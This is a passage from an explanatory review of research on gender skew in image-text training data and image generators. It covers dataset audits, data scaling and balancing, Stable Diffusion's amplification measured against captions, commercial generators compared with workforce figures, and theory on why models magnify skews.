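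The rise in the Hate Content Rate is evidence that the two datasets differ in composition, because more data from an unchanged source could raise the rate only by chance. If the smaller dataset were a random sample of the larger, the two rates would agree to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. At the LAION-400M rate, LAION-2B-en would contain at most 7.1 million flagged captions, but the team's estimate from the larger dataset was at least 7.9 million.

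The models also differ in how long they were trained. OpenCLIP's LAION-400M models processed about 13 billion pairs in about 32 passes over their data. According to their file names, the main LAION-2B-en models processed 32 to 34 billion pairs, with different batch sizes (the number of pairs a model processes at each step). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that longer training alone strengthens the link between gender and occupation, so training length could account for some of the changes that the audits attribute to dataset size.

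Birhane and colleagues nevertheless say that the harm in their results could be "directly attributed to dataset scaling". The study's design can't support that claim, but the study is relevant in practice because developers who want a bigger dataset often have to crawl further and accept worse matches, as LAION did. The audits are evidence about that practice, though they cover only one pair of datasets and their results differ between models.

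### Changing only the size

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a cleaner test in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web with very little filtering, then drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP, on all three datasets. Each model was trained on 100 billion pairs in total, counting repeats, so the smallest dataset was used 100 times and the largest once. Training length was therefore the same for every model, and the datasets had the same composition apart from sampling error.

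The first test measured how often a model preferred the label "Male" to "Female" for random pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of images, mostly of objects and animals. A model with no overall preference for either label would choose each about half the time.

| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ViT-L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
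| ViT-H (largest) | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

The preference rose slightly in one design, fell slightly in another, and fell and then rose in the third. A hundredfold increase in data did not dilute the skew or consistently make it worse. Wang and colleagues also showed the models pictures of men and women and asked them to choose between two occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not reduce the association between gender and occupation.

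The extra data did help with rare subjects. A ViT-L model's accuracy at recognising where photographs of household items came from rose from 35.9% with 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion. Accuracy also improved more on languages with little text online than on common ones. Telugu, for example, makes up 0.036% of the data, or about 360,000 pairs in the smallest dataset and 36 million in the largest. This roughly fits the sampling argument, since more data helps when a model has few examples of something, but a model that has already seen millions of men and women gains nothing from a more precise count.

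Accuracy did not always become more equal as coverage improved. The gap in accuracy between world regions was smaller with 100 billion pairs than with 1 billion in all three designs, but the gap between richer and poorer households barely changed in two of them.

These results apply to datasets that were already very large. With a billion pairs, sampling error is negligible for any common word, so the experiment can't show what happens at the sizes where small skews first become learnable. The models also match pictures with words rather than generating pictures.

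### Changing the mix

If size alone does little, changing the dataset's contents is more promising, but common ways of cleaning or shrinking a dataset can worsen disparities. Wang and colleagues compared three English datasets of 5 billion pairs: a random sample, one filtered by CLIP and one filtered by another model trained to spot mismatched captions. The CLIP filter improved results on standard tests, which mostly reflect Western countries, but both filters hurt results on culturally diverse pictures. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman (2024) found that removing near-duplicates to save computing sometimes reinforced existing gender disparities, and developed a version that reduces this effect.

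Balancing changes the mix on purpose. The method that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used in their CLIP experiments gives each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which sets its chance of staying in the dataset. For gender and a list of occupations, the weights have to meet two conditions as nearly as possible:

- overall balance: the average of q(s − π) is close to 0
- balance within each occupation: the average of q(s − π)y is close to 0

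Here s is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 if it doesn't, π is the target share of women, and y is 1 if the pair involves the occupation. Suppose a dataset has 250 pictures of female engineers and 750 of male engineers, and the target is 50%. Keeping all the pictures of women and a third of the pictures of men satisfies the second condition. The method searches for weights that stay close to the overall proportion of pairs to be kept. In practice it could keep 90% of the pairs.

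The researchers tested the method on SigLIP models that saw 10 billion examples from a quality-filtered dataset. They showed a model one picture of a man and one of a woman, asked which person had a given occupation, and measured the difference between how often it chose the man and the woman. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced this difference from 38.8 to 29.9 points in one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 in another and from 28.4 to 20.5 in a third. At a difference of 29.9 points, the model still picked the same gender about 65% of the time. Balancing removed only 12% to 28% of the measured bias, even though this version of balancing also broke the indirect links that can weaken its effect on occupations.

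With balanced data, these models' accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and they got slightly better at matching pictures with captions. In earlier tests on less filtered data, balancing had made caption matching worse. The researchers traced that to the removal of pictures with people, which are common in caption-matching tests but rare in ImageNet.

Some biases depend on when in training a model gets balanced data. CLIP's general preference for "man" over "woman" depends heavily on the data used at the end of training, even if that is only the final 10%. A short final stage on balanced data can therefore correct this preference, but it does much less to weaken the link between gender and occupation, so the researchers recommend using balanced data from the start.

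## Are generated images more skewed than the training data or the world?

Researchers can directly check whether a generator exaggerates the skews in its training data only if they can search that data, as they could with Stable Diffusion. Seshadri and colleagues compared images from versions 1.4 and 1.5 with LAION-2B-en, the dataset used to train both. In their simplest comparison, version 1.4 amplified gender skews by an average of 12.57 percentage points. Most of that amplification disappeared when they compared the outputs with training images whose captions resembled the prompts.

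### Sixty-two occupations and four prompts

The study covers 62 occupations. The training images show mostly men for some (engineer, CEO), mostly women for others (dietitian, receptionist), and a more even split for the rest. Seshadri and colleagues put each occupation into four prompts: "A photo of the face of a/an ...", "A portrait photo of a/an ...", "A photo of a/an ... smiling" and "A photo of a/an ... at work". They generated 500 images for each pair of occupation and prompt, or 124,000 per version of the model, at the default guidance scale of 7.5.

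For each occupation, they randomly selected 500 training images whose captions contained its name. From both the training and generated images, they kept only those with a single face that CLIP labelled as a man or a woman with at least 90% probability. Seven people also labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98% of them.

They then calculated A, the change in distance from an even split, for each occupation and prompt. The average was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5. For version 1.4, the average ranged from 10.24 points with the "face" prompt to 17.57 with the "portrait" prompt.

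These averages leave out occupations whose skew changed direction. In version 1.4, nine occupations flipped under all four prompts, five toward men and four toward women. Women were 65% of the supervisors in the training images but 5% to 18% of those in the generated images. Among authors, the share of women rose from 43% to between 53% and 84%.

### Why the captions matter

The prompts never mention gender, but 59.5% of the training captions do, through words such as "woman", pronouns or first names. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training images but only 30% of the male ones. Across all occupations, captions were less likely to mark someone as a woman where women were more common (a correlation of −0.46).

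Removing the captions that state gender therefore removes 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Women are 17.6% of the mechanics in the full sample, and the odds of a woman in what remains are:

(17.6 / 82.4) × (0.32 / 0.70) ≈ 0.098

That is a share of about 9%. With the "face" prompt, 1.6% of version 1.4's images of mechanics showed women, so the measured amplification for mechanics falls from 16 percentage points to about 7, even though the outputs haven't changed.

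A generator learns which images go with which captions, so a prompt without gender words should produce something like the images whose captions had none. Let g be the share of an occupation's captions that state gender. The share of women in all the training images is then a weighted average:

T = g × T(gender stated) + (1 − g) × T(gender not stated)

For engineers, Seshadri and colleagues give 40% women among training images whose captions state gender and 10% among those whose captions don't. An equal mix of the two gives the overall figure of 25%. The captions that don't state gender are the most like the prompt, and a model that generates 10% women matches their images. The 15-point amplification calculated earlier therefore disappears when the model's output is compared only with those images.

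The study's detailed results are less tidy than the engineer example. Women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample, but no more than 2.6% of those version 1.4 generated with any prompt. Version 1.5 generated 10.6% women with the "face" prompt but less than 2% with the other three. Most of these prompts still amplified the skew relative to the 10% benchmark.

### Making the comparison fairer

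Captions differ from prompts in other ways too. A picture with "president" in its caption may show the president of a charity, a business association or a basketball team, whereas Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader. Captions containing "teacher" included percussion and guitar teachers, while the model drew people in classrooms.

To reduce these differences, Seshadri and colleagues used a separate language model to turn each caption and prompt into a list of numbers, and kept the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, on a scale where 1 means identical. The "president" captions now mostly described world leaders. The researchers also combined this method with removing captions that state gender.

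| Training captions in the comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| The 500 closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| The closest, without those that state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The generated images are the same in every row, and only the training images they are compared with change. Together, the two adjustments remove 65% of the amplification in version 1.4.

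In another test, the researchers kept the same training sample but used the original captions as prompts, generating ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions that don't state gender. The model might have memorised those captions, so the researchers had GPT-3.5, a language model, paraphrase them. The results were similar, at 0.69 and 2.49 points.

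The 0.68 figure partly reflects the design of the test, because a caption that includes a word like "woman" largely determines the gender of the person in the generated image. For such captions, the generated images matched the gender of the training image 98.4% of the time. The 2.05 figure is more informative, but captions without gender words often describe clothes or activities that hint at gender. Seshadri and colleagues treat the result of this test as a lower bound on amplification.

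### Is the rest still amplification?

These results suggest that Stable Diffusion amplifies bias only slightly, if amplification means distorting what the model learned about a given text. The gap shrinks as the texts match more closely. This fits the earlier finding that a word's gender skew in LAION-400M predicts the skew of the images Stable Diffusion generates for it.

The mismatch between prompts and captions explains most of the 12.57-point amplification, but people who write short prompts still experience it. Someone who types "a photo of a mechanic" will usually get a more skewed set of pictures than the dataset's own pictures of mechanics.

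Some amplification also remains after every adjustment. With the closest captions and no stated gender, version 1.4 amplified skews by 8.72 points with the "portrait" prompt and 4.05 with the "at work" prompt, both significantly different from zero. The other two prompts gave 1.11 and 3.06 points, which chance could explain. The 0.68 and 2.05 points from the caption test are small but statistically significant.

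The study can't show where this remainder comes from. The texts may still differ in ways the adjustments missed. Stable Diffusion also encodes prompts with part of CLIP, so the remainder includes any skew from that component. Training and sampling could add further skew.

As a remedy, Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to look more like the prompts people use. If none of the captions for engineers mentioned gender, the images captioned without gender words would include all the engineers, 25% of them women, instead of a subset that is 10% women. A model that copied its data would then draw more women when the prompt didn't specify gender.

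### One occupation, four answers

An average over 62 occupations can also hide how much depends on the wording. Women were 29.2% of the attorneys in the training images. The four prompts gave very different results in version 1.4:

| Prompt | Women in outputs | A | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the face | 42.8% | −13.6 | de-amplification |
| Portrait photo | 9.4% | 19.8 | amplification |
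| Smiling | 43.1% | −13.9 | de-amplification |
| At work | 65.1% | – | the skew has reversed |

A researcher who used only the "portrait" prompt would conclude that the model strongly amplifies the skew among attorneys, while one who used only the "face" prompt would conclude the opposite. The results for surgeons varied even more. Women were 30% of surgeons in the training images, 16% with the "portrait" prompt and 82.5% with both the "face" and "at work" prompts.

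Commercial systems can be just as sensitive to a prompt's wording. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two of them with four prompts that asked for a photorealistic picture of a person without naming an occupation, and generated 400 images per prompt. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2% men for "a human being" but 72.5% women for "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced mostly women for all four prompts, from 86.5% to 99.5%.

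It is less clear whether newer models are more sensitive to phrasing than older ones. Gupta and Brown found that the standard deviation of the share of men across five phrasings rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But they generated only 20 images per phrasing and occupation, so chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

### Comparing outputs with the workforce

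Most audits compare outputs with labour statistics because this works even when the training data is private. Gupta and Brown describe two early audits from 2023. Bianchi and colleagues found that images from Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 reflected historical stereotypes more than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found that men and White people dominated pictures of about 150 occupations.

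The largest comparison since then is *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). It covers two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, all of which are open models. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, all beginning with gender-neutral words such as "a person" or "a colleague". They generated 200 images per prompt with each model and removed those with no recognisable gender or with both men and women, which left about 2.3 million. A vision-language model assigned the gender labels. On a separate set of 229 photographs, its labels matched human labels for all but one.

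Women appeared in about 88% of baby care images and 68% of laundry images, but in only 3% of mowing images and 24% of images about making or worrying about money. Occupation prompts were the most polarised. Women made up about 96% of the people shown in nursing jobs and close to 0% of those shown installing things. Object prompts gave much more balanced results, so studies that look only at occupations measure these models where they are most skewed.

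For 365 of the occupations, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the images with US workforce figures. They checked whether the majority gender in each occupation had a larger share of the images than of the workforce. They report the results as shares of all 365 occupations, which work out as follows within each group:

| Model | Male-majority jobs where men's share rose | Female-majority jobs where women's share rose |
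|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models amplified the skew in most male-majority jobs. In female-majority jobs the results were mixed, and two of the models reduced the skew more often than they amplified it. However, "reduced" includes jobs where the majority flipped, so an occupation that went from 90% women in the workforce to 10% in the images would count as a reduction. The comparison also ignores the size of each change.

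### Two tendencies at once

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) helps explain why results differ between male-majority and female-majority jobs. The study gave 13 commercial generators 75 prompts about people at work. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells the evaluation software.

| Type of profession | Men in US workforce | Men in generated images |
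|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes. They do in the sense that the gap in men's share between stereotypically male and female professions widened from 64 points to 70.5. But men's share rose in every row, so the stereotypically female professions are slightly less skewed in the images than in the workforce.

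An exaggeration of stereotypes combined with a general lean toward men would produce this pattern. Both lower the share of women in male-majority jobs, but in female-majority jobs exaggeration raises it, so the result depends on which tendency is stronger. The odds that an image showed a woman were about a third of the workforce odds in the male professions, just under half in the neutral ones and 70% in the female ones. A lean toward men alone would have cut the odds by about the same factor in all three groups. Sampling settings such as guidance may also affect male-majority and female-majority jobs differently.

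The share of men among the people drawn also varied a lot across the 13 generators. It was 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 and 73.3% for Recraft V3. With one image per prompt, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. A balanced total is weak evidence of balance within occupations, because a generator that drew every mechanic as a man and every nurse as a woman could still reach 50% overall.

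### When two audits disagree

Gupta and Brown report a much stronger lean toward men. Men made up 57.6% of their images even for the ten historically female occupations combined. On average, women's share of the images was 27 percentage points below their share of the workforce in Stable Diffusion 1.5. This gap grew to 31 points in SDXL, then fell to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with those of Seshadri and colleagues, who tested version 1.5 at the same guidance scale. Gupta and Brown found that at least 76% of the teachers in version 1.5 were men, while Seshadri and colleagues found that 58% to 87% were women, depending on the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues also found that at least 95% of hairdressers were women, while Gupta and Brown found that most hair stylists were men.

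Different prompts may explain part of this. The studies also filtered images differently. Seshadri and colleagues dropped those without a single clear face, whereas Gupta and Brown labeled every image. Their classifier, DeepFace, got the gender wrong in roughly 7% of generated faces in a separate test, far too few errors to turn a large majority of women into a large majority of men. Neither study resolves the disagreement. The figures from Seshadri and colleagues seem more reliable for female-majority jobs, because they had more people check more images and left out the unclear ones.

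### Recent commercial systems

Audits published in 2026 show that images from commercial generators differ from workforce figures in both directions. In summer 2024, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026, *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*) asked three generators for pictures of critical care doctors, collecting 300 images for each model and specialty. The US workforce figures are for fully qualified doctors.

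| Women among critical care doctors | Adult | Paediatric |
|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | 60.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 78.3% | 77.3% |

DALL-E 3 reversed the skew among doctors who treat adults. About 90% of those it drew were not White, compared with 45.6% of the real ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have adjusted the model to show underrepresented groups more often, but they couldn't confirm this because the details aren't public.

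Other systems produced images closer to an even gender split than the real workforce, without reversing the skew. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* found that men were 69% of the ophthalmologists in AI images, compared with 73% in the United States and 71% in Canada. In Gupta and Brown's data, women were 55% of the social workers that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew, compared with 82% of real social workers. Contreras also found that the generator with the best fairness scores de-amplified stereotypes. "Fairer" fits some of these cases better than others, since the images of social workers are more balanced only because the model drew a far smaller share of women than the profession has.

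Many systems still exaggerate the share of men. *Seeing Is Believing?* found that men made up 82% of the specialty doctors pictured by two image generators, but 47% of those working for the National Health Service in England. LawNext's *AI video tools depict lawyers and judges as women* (2026) describes a study by the video software company Kapwing, in which women were 21.6% of the lawyers shown by four video tools, including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, but 41.2% of US lawyers. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew women for only 11 of 67 occupations. Seven of those are majority-female in the United States, and three of the others have no published figure.

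Correcting a gender skew doesn't necessarily correct a racial one. The two systems that Balestri tested had opposite gender skews, but a classifier labelled about 96% of the people in each system's images as White.

### What each comparison can establish

Comparing generated images with the workforce can show that they misrepresent a profession only if people agree on which statistic to use. For scientists, Gupta and Brown used a benchmark of 48% women, while *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 30%. In the latter study, 32% of the scientists generated by Meta's Emu were women, which is 2 points above that study's benchmark but 16 points below Gupta and Brown's. Similarly, women made up 60.3% of the paediatric critical care doctors generated by Stable Diffusion 3.0, which is too high for qualified doctors but close to the 65.2% among trainees.

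Many users may want generated images to match the real workforce. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, showed 719 Americans sets of ten AI-generated people, such as CEOs or nurses, with anywhere from zero to ten women. The proportions participants found appropriate were close to those they believed to be real, and consistently different from an even split. Richter and colleagues note that these preferences don't settle what is ethically right. People's beliefs about a profession may also be wrong.

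Working out how much of a gap comes from the training data and how much from the model requires figures for the workforce, the training images and the outputs. The table below combines the US workforce shares that Gupta and Brown used with the training and output shares that Seshadri and colleagues measured for version 1.4.

| Share of women | US workforce | Training images | Outputs, across four prompts |
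|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 31% | 15% | 2–12% |
| Scientist | 48% | 33% | 23–29% |
| Programmer | 22% | 23% | about 0% |
| Nurse | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| Librarian | 84% | 74% | 84–95% |

For CEOs and scientists, more of the gap between the workforce and the outputs was already in the training images. For programmers, the training images almost exactly matched the workforce, and women disappeared only in the outputs. For librarians, the model produced 84% women with the "portrait" prompt, the same as the workforce. This match is misleading because the model reached it by amplifying a skew that was weaker in the training data than in reality. The training column covers all captions that name the occupation, so the difference between training images and outputs in each row includes the mismatch between captions and prompts.

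Outside researchers can't measure the skew in the training data of DALL-E 3, Midjourney or Gemini. An audit of these systems can therefore measure what users see, but it can't separate the effects of the data from those of training, sampling or deliberate correction.

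## Why can training magnify a small skew?

A classifier that always gives the more likely answer magnifies a skew even if it has learned the right proportions. If 60% of the people in pictures that give no clue to gender are men, it will label 100% of them as men.

Clear pictures weaken the effect. If half the pictures show gender clearly and half give no clue, the classifier labels 60% of the clear ones and all of the unclear ones as men, which is 80% overall. If a fraction c of the pictures is clear, the share labelled as men is:

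0.6c + (1 − c) = 1 − 0.4c

A more accurate classifier therefore amplifies less in this example, and the share returns to 60% only when every picture is clear.

A generator avoids this step because it samples at random, and its training also discourages exaggeration. A language model that gives a probability q to an outcome with a true share of 60% pays an average penalty of:

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

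The penalty is lowest when q is 0.6, at 0.67 nats, and rises to 0.98 nats when q is 0.9. Guidance and temperature can still push a trained model towards likelier outputs, but training itself magnifies a skew only if the generator learns the wrong proportions. Experiments on classifiers can show which patterns a model learns first. But the amplification they measure includes the effect of picking the likelier label, so it only partly applies to generators.

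### Planting a bias in a classifier

Hall and colleagues ran the most controlled version of such an experiment. They used Fashion MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs of 100 kinds of things. They randomly called half of the categories positive and the other half negative, and trained networks to tell the two apart. To create two groups, they inverted some of the pictures, making light areas dark and dark areas light. They inverted positive pictures at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative ones at 1/2 + ε. If ε is 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so 80% of the inverted pictures were negative.

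Inverting a picture doesn't change what it shows, but inversion is easy to detect and helps predict the label. The researchers used Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure to check whether the link between inversion and the label was stronger in the networks' predictions than in the data.

The networks amplified the planted bias at every level between ε = 0 and the maximum of 1/2. They did not amplify it at 0, because there was no bias, or at 1/2, because the bias could not increase. Unlike in the 60% example, they mostly amplified small skews less than large ones, probably because most pictures gave them other evidence about the label.

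Amplification also changed during training. On CIFAR-100 with ε at 0.3, it was strongest early on, when the networks were already accurate on pictures that fitted the planted pattern but did badly on those that broke it. It then declined as overall accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. Hall and colleagues think the networks learned the easy clue first and the content of the pictures later. To test this, they trained networks to detect inversion instead, with the content as the misleading clue. These networks weakened the bias early in training.

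Higher accuracy did not always mean less amplification. Accuracy rose steadily as networks got deeper and wider, but amplification fell to a minimum at a middling size and then rose. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it can't extract much else, while a large one can learn both the content and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. They found a similar conflict when they varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

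Hall and colleagues also trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures, keeping the planted bias and the number of training steps the same. Beyond a certain size, more data reduced amplification, which fits the idea that a network with more examples models the data more accurately. But amplification was also low when data were very scarce. They think these networks memorised quirks of the few pictures they had and never properly learned the planted bias. This effect of dataset size is separate from sampling error, which changes how skewed the dataset itself is.

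These results are hard to apply to image generators for two reasons. First, the networks output the likelier label. Second, the experiment measured how group membership affected the predicted category, whereas a prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" fixes the category and leaves the model to determine the group. The finding most likely to apply to image generators is that networks rely on whatever is easiest to learn, especially when they are small or early in training.

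### One model for two groups

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that amplification can arise even when a dataset contains equal numbers from each group. The paper uses the term differently, to mean that the gap in prediction error between groups is larger when they share one model than when each group has its own.

The theory uses ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. A random projection first mixes the d original features into m new ones, and the model learns one weight for each. Given n examples, it minimises:

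(1/n)‖XSη − Y‖² + λ‖η‖²

X holds the features, Y holds the numbers to predict, S does the random mixing, η holds the m learned weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing m changes the model's size without changing the data, which makes this model a simplified stand-in for a neural network.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the average squared errors on the two groups. The theory compares them in three ways:

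- Expected Difficulty Disparity (EDD): the gap between R₁ and R₂ when each group has its own model
- Observed Difficulty Disparity (ODD): the gap when both groups share one model
- Amplification of Difficulty Disparity (ADD): ODD divided by EDD

An ADD above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap.

A small example shows how this can happen with balanced groups. Suppose there is one feature, unlimited data and equal numbers in each group. The correct weight is 3 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, and the feature's variance is 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. Separate models would find both weights exactly, so both errors would be zero. A shared model has to choose a single weight w that minimises:

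2(w − 3)² + w²

The best choice is 2, which gives an error of 2 for group 1 and 4 for group 2. Even when the groups are the same size, the shared model fits group 1 better because that group's feature varies more, so mistakes on it add more to the overall error.

With limited data, the size of the model matters too. Subramonian and colleagues mapped ADD against two ratios, features per example (d/n) and parameters per example (m/n), for 10,000 examples split evenly between two groups. When there are more features than examples, say 15,000, the theory predicts this pattern:

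| Parameters | What happens | ADD |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Each separate model can just fit its own 5,000 examples, and the gap between their errors peaks | Below 1 |
| 10,000 | The shared model can just fit all 10,000 examples, and its gap peaks | Far above 1 |
| Many more | Both gaps level off | Still above 1 |

The peaks occur because a model with barely enough parameters to fit every example also has to fit the noise in them, which makes it very inaccurate on new data.

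A shared model can also narrow the gap. Subramonian and colleagues randomly coloured handwritten digits red or green, mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones, and trained neural networks on them. A network trained only on green digits learned from poor labels, whereas a shared network could also learn from the more accurate labels on the red digits. As the theory predicted, the shared network had the smaller gap.

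This theory is more relevant to how well a generator draws each group than to how often. It doesn't predict, for example, what share of the engineers in a generator's pictures will be women. A generator could draw two groups equally often and still draw one of them less well. The theory also assumes roughly normally distributed data and a linear model, and the researchers warn that bias may arise differently in nonlinear networks.

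### Deeper generators, fewer men

In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models without prompts and directly measured how often each type of image appeared in the output. They varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that turn a picture into an increasingly abstract description. Their first experiments used handwritten 6s and 9s, in proportions from 90–10 to 60–40. With two blocks, the proportions of generated digits roughly matched the training data. Deeper models generated the rarer digit less often than it appeared in the data.

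They then used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces, and generated 10,000 faces with each model.

| Encoding blocks | Men in generated faces |
|---|---|
| Training data | 41.7% |
| 2 | 40.3% |
| 2, with many more parameters | 40.9% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 30.4% |
| 6 | 28.9% |

With six blocks, the skew towards women grew by 12.8 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in a sample of 10,000. The odds of a woman rose from about 1.4 to 1 in the data to 2.5 to 1 in the outputs. The six-block model's pictures were also more varied by a standard measure of how much images differ visually, so visual variety doesn't guarantee accurate proportions.

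The large two-block model had about as many parameters as the six-block model, yet it almost matched the data, so parameter count alone can't explain the result. Hakemi and colleagues conclude that abstraction is responsible, but their comparison doesn't isolate it, because adding blocks also changes how information flows through a network and how easy the network is to train. The table gives one figure per depth and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

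Hakemi and colleagues compare generation to rolling downhill. Each remembered picture, or blend of pictures, is the bottom of a valley, and random noise rolls into a nearby valley. More abstraction smooths the landscape, so neighbouring valleys merge. The researchers argue that a merged valley is much more likely to produce the majority group.

The likelier-label mechanism also applies here, because merging valleys works like a majority vote. Suppose 60% of the original valleys belong to one group, and valleys merge at random in sets of three. That group will have the majority in 64.8% of the merged valleys, or 73.3% if they merge in sets of nine. If every merged valley produced only its majority group, the outputs would have the same skew.

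But a diffusion model could still produce both groups from a merged valley in the right proportions, and it would if it had learned its training distribution exactly. The argument suggests how an imperfect model might exaggerate a skew, but it doesn't prove that deep models must.

Zhang and colleagues also used CelebA, and in their largest model the clear-cut attributes, including "Male", shifted by an average of only 0.71 points. They varied the network's width rather than its depth, and the wider model shifted less than the narrower one. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, but together they suggest that the large shift depends on the design or training of the deep models rather than on diffusion models in general. Sampler settings may also have contributed, because Roos and colleagues found that they can strengthen or weaken a planted bias without changing the trained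 model.

### When do diffusion models learn proportions?

Three theoretical papers from 2026 help explain why a diffusion model might learn what two groups look like but get their shares wrong. To remove noise, a model needs to estimate which group a noisy picture probably came from. Klinger, Urfin and colleagues (2026), in *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn*, analyse a simple case in which the data form two clusters of the same shape. If ω is the share of group A, the probability that a noisy picture belongs to A minus the probability that it belongs to B is:

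tanh( s + ½ ln(ω / (1 − ω)) )

Here s measures how strongly the picture itself indicates A. The share ω enters only through the second term, which is 0 for an even split and 0.69 for an 80–20 split. In a picture with little noise, s might be 5. The result is then above 0.999 for either split, so the model can remove the noise well without knowing the shares. If there is enough noise to make s zero, the shares matter, because the result is 0 for an even split and 0.6 for an 80–20 split. In almost pure noise they matter little again, because hardly any trace of either group is left.

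Klinger and colleagues show that a model trained only at low noise levels learns what the groups look like but not their shares of the data, however long it trains. In their simplified model, the learned share stayed at its starting value of 50%. Training near the noise level where the groups begin to blur together taught the model both.

When Klinger and colleagues trained a small neural network across many noise levels, as ordinary training does, on artificial data with an 80–20 split, its outputs passed through a nearly even split before reaching 80–20. Stopping early would have weakened the skew, the opposite of what Hall and colleagues found in classifiers. A test on handwritten 3s and 6s, 80% of them 6s, was less clear because the model learned the shapes and the proportions at about the same time.

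A well-trained model can get the proportions nearly right, according to Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. They define a sensitivity index, L, that measures how much the training error grows when a model has the wrong share. If a model's estimate of the share is off by e, then:

e² ≤ (training error) / L

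If the training error is 0.001 and L is 1, the share can be off by at most about three percentage points. If L is only 0.1, it can be off by up to ten. For two bell-shaped clusters, L provably cannot be too small under mild conditions, so a model with low training error will have nearly the right share.

They then trained models on handwritten 1s and 8s, 40% of them 1s. With a standard noise schedule, which sets how quickly noise is added or removed, the share of 1s in the outputs was within 1% (less than half a percentage point) of the true share. When they changed the schedule to make L ten times smaller, the error grew to 31% (about 12 points). The pictures looked about as good as before, so checking image quality alone would not have revealed the error.

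Rare groups may be harder to learn. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) find that a model can infer a very rare class only later in the denoising process, when less noise remains. For 10,000-dimensional data in which the rare class makes up 1% of examples, their formula puts this point at about half the diffusion time of a common class. A milder imbalance such as 70–30 causes no such delay in the limit of very high-dimensional data.

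Nicoletti and colleagues also found that how soon a model learns a category usually depends more on the variety within that category than on its share of the data. They trained image generators on pairs of clothing categories from Fashion MNIST, with sneakers making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures. The models tended to start copying training pictures from the more varied category first. If training stops at a point that suits one category, the model may therefore already be memorising another or may not have learned it well enough. The experiment measured memorisation, not how often each category appeared in the output, so it doesn't show that the rarer category became rarer still.

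None of the three papers repeats the depth experiment. Their results are compatible with it, since an imperfectly trained deep model could learn the wrong shares. But they give no general reason why the error would favour the majority.

### From digits to billions of images

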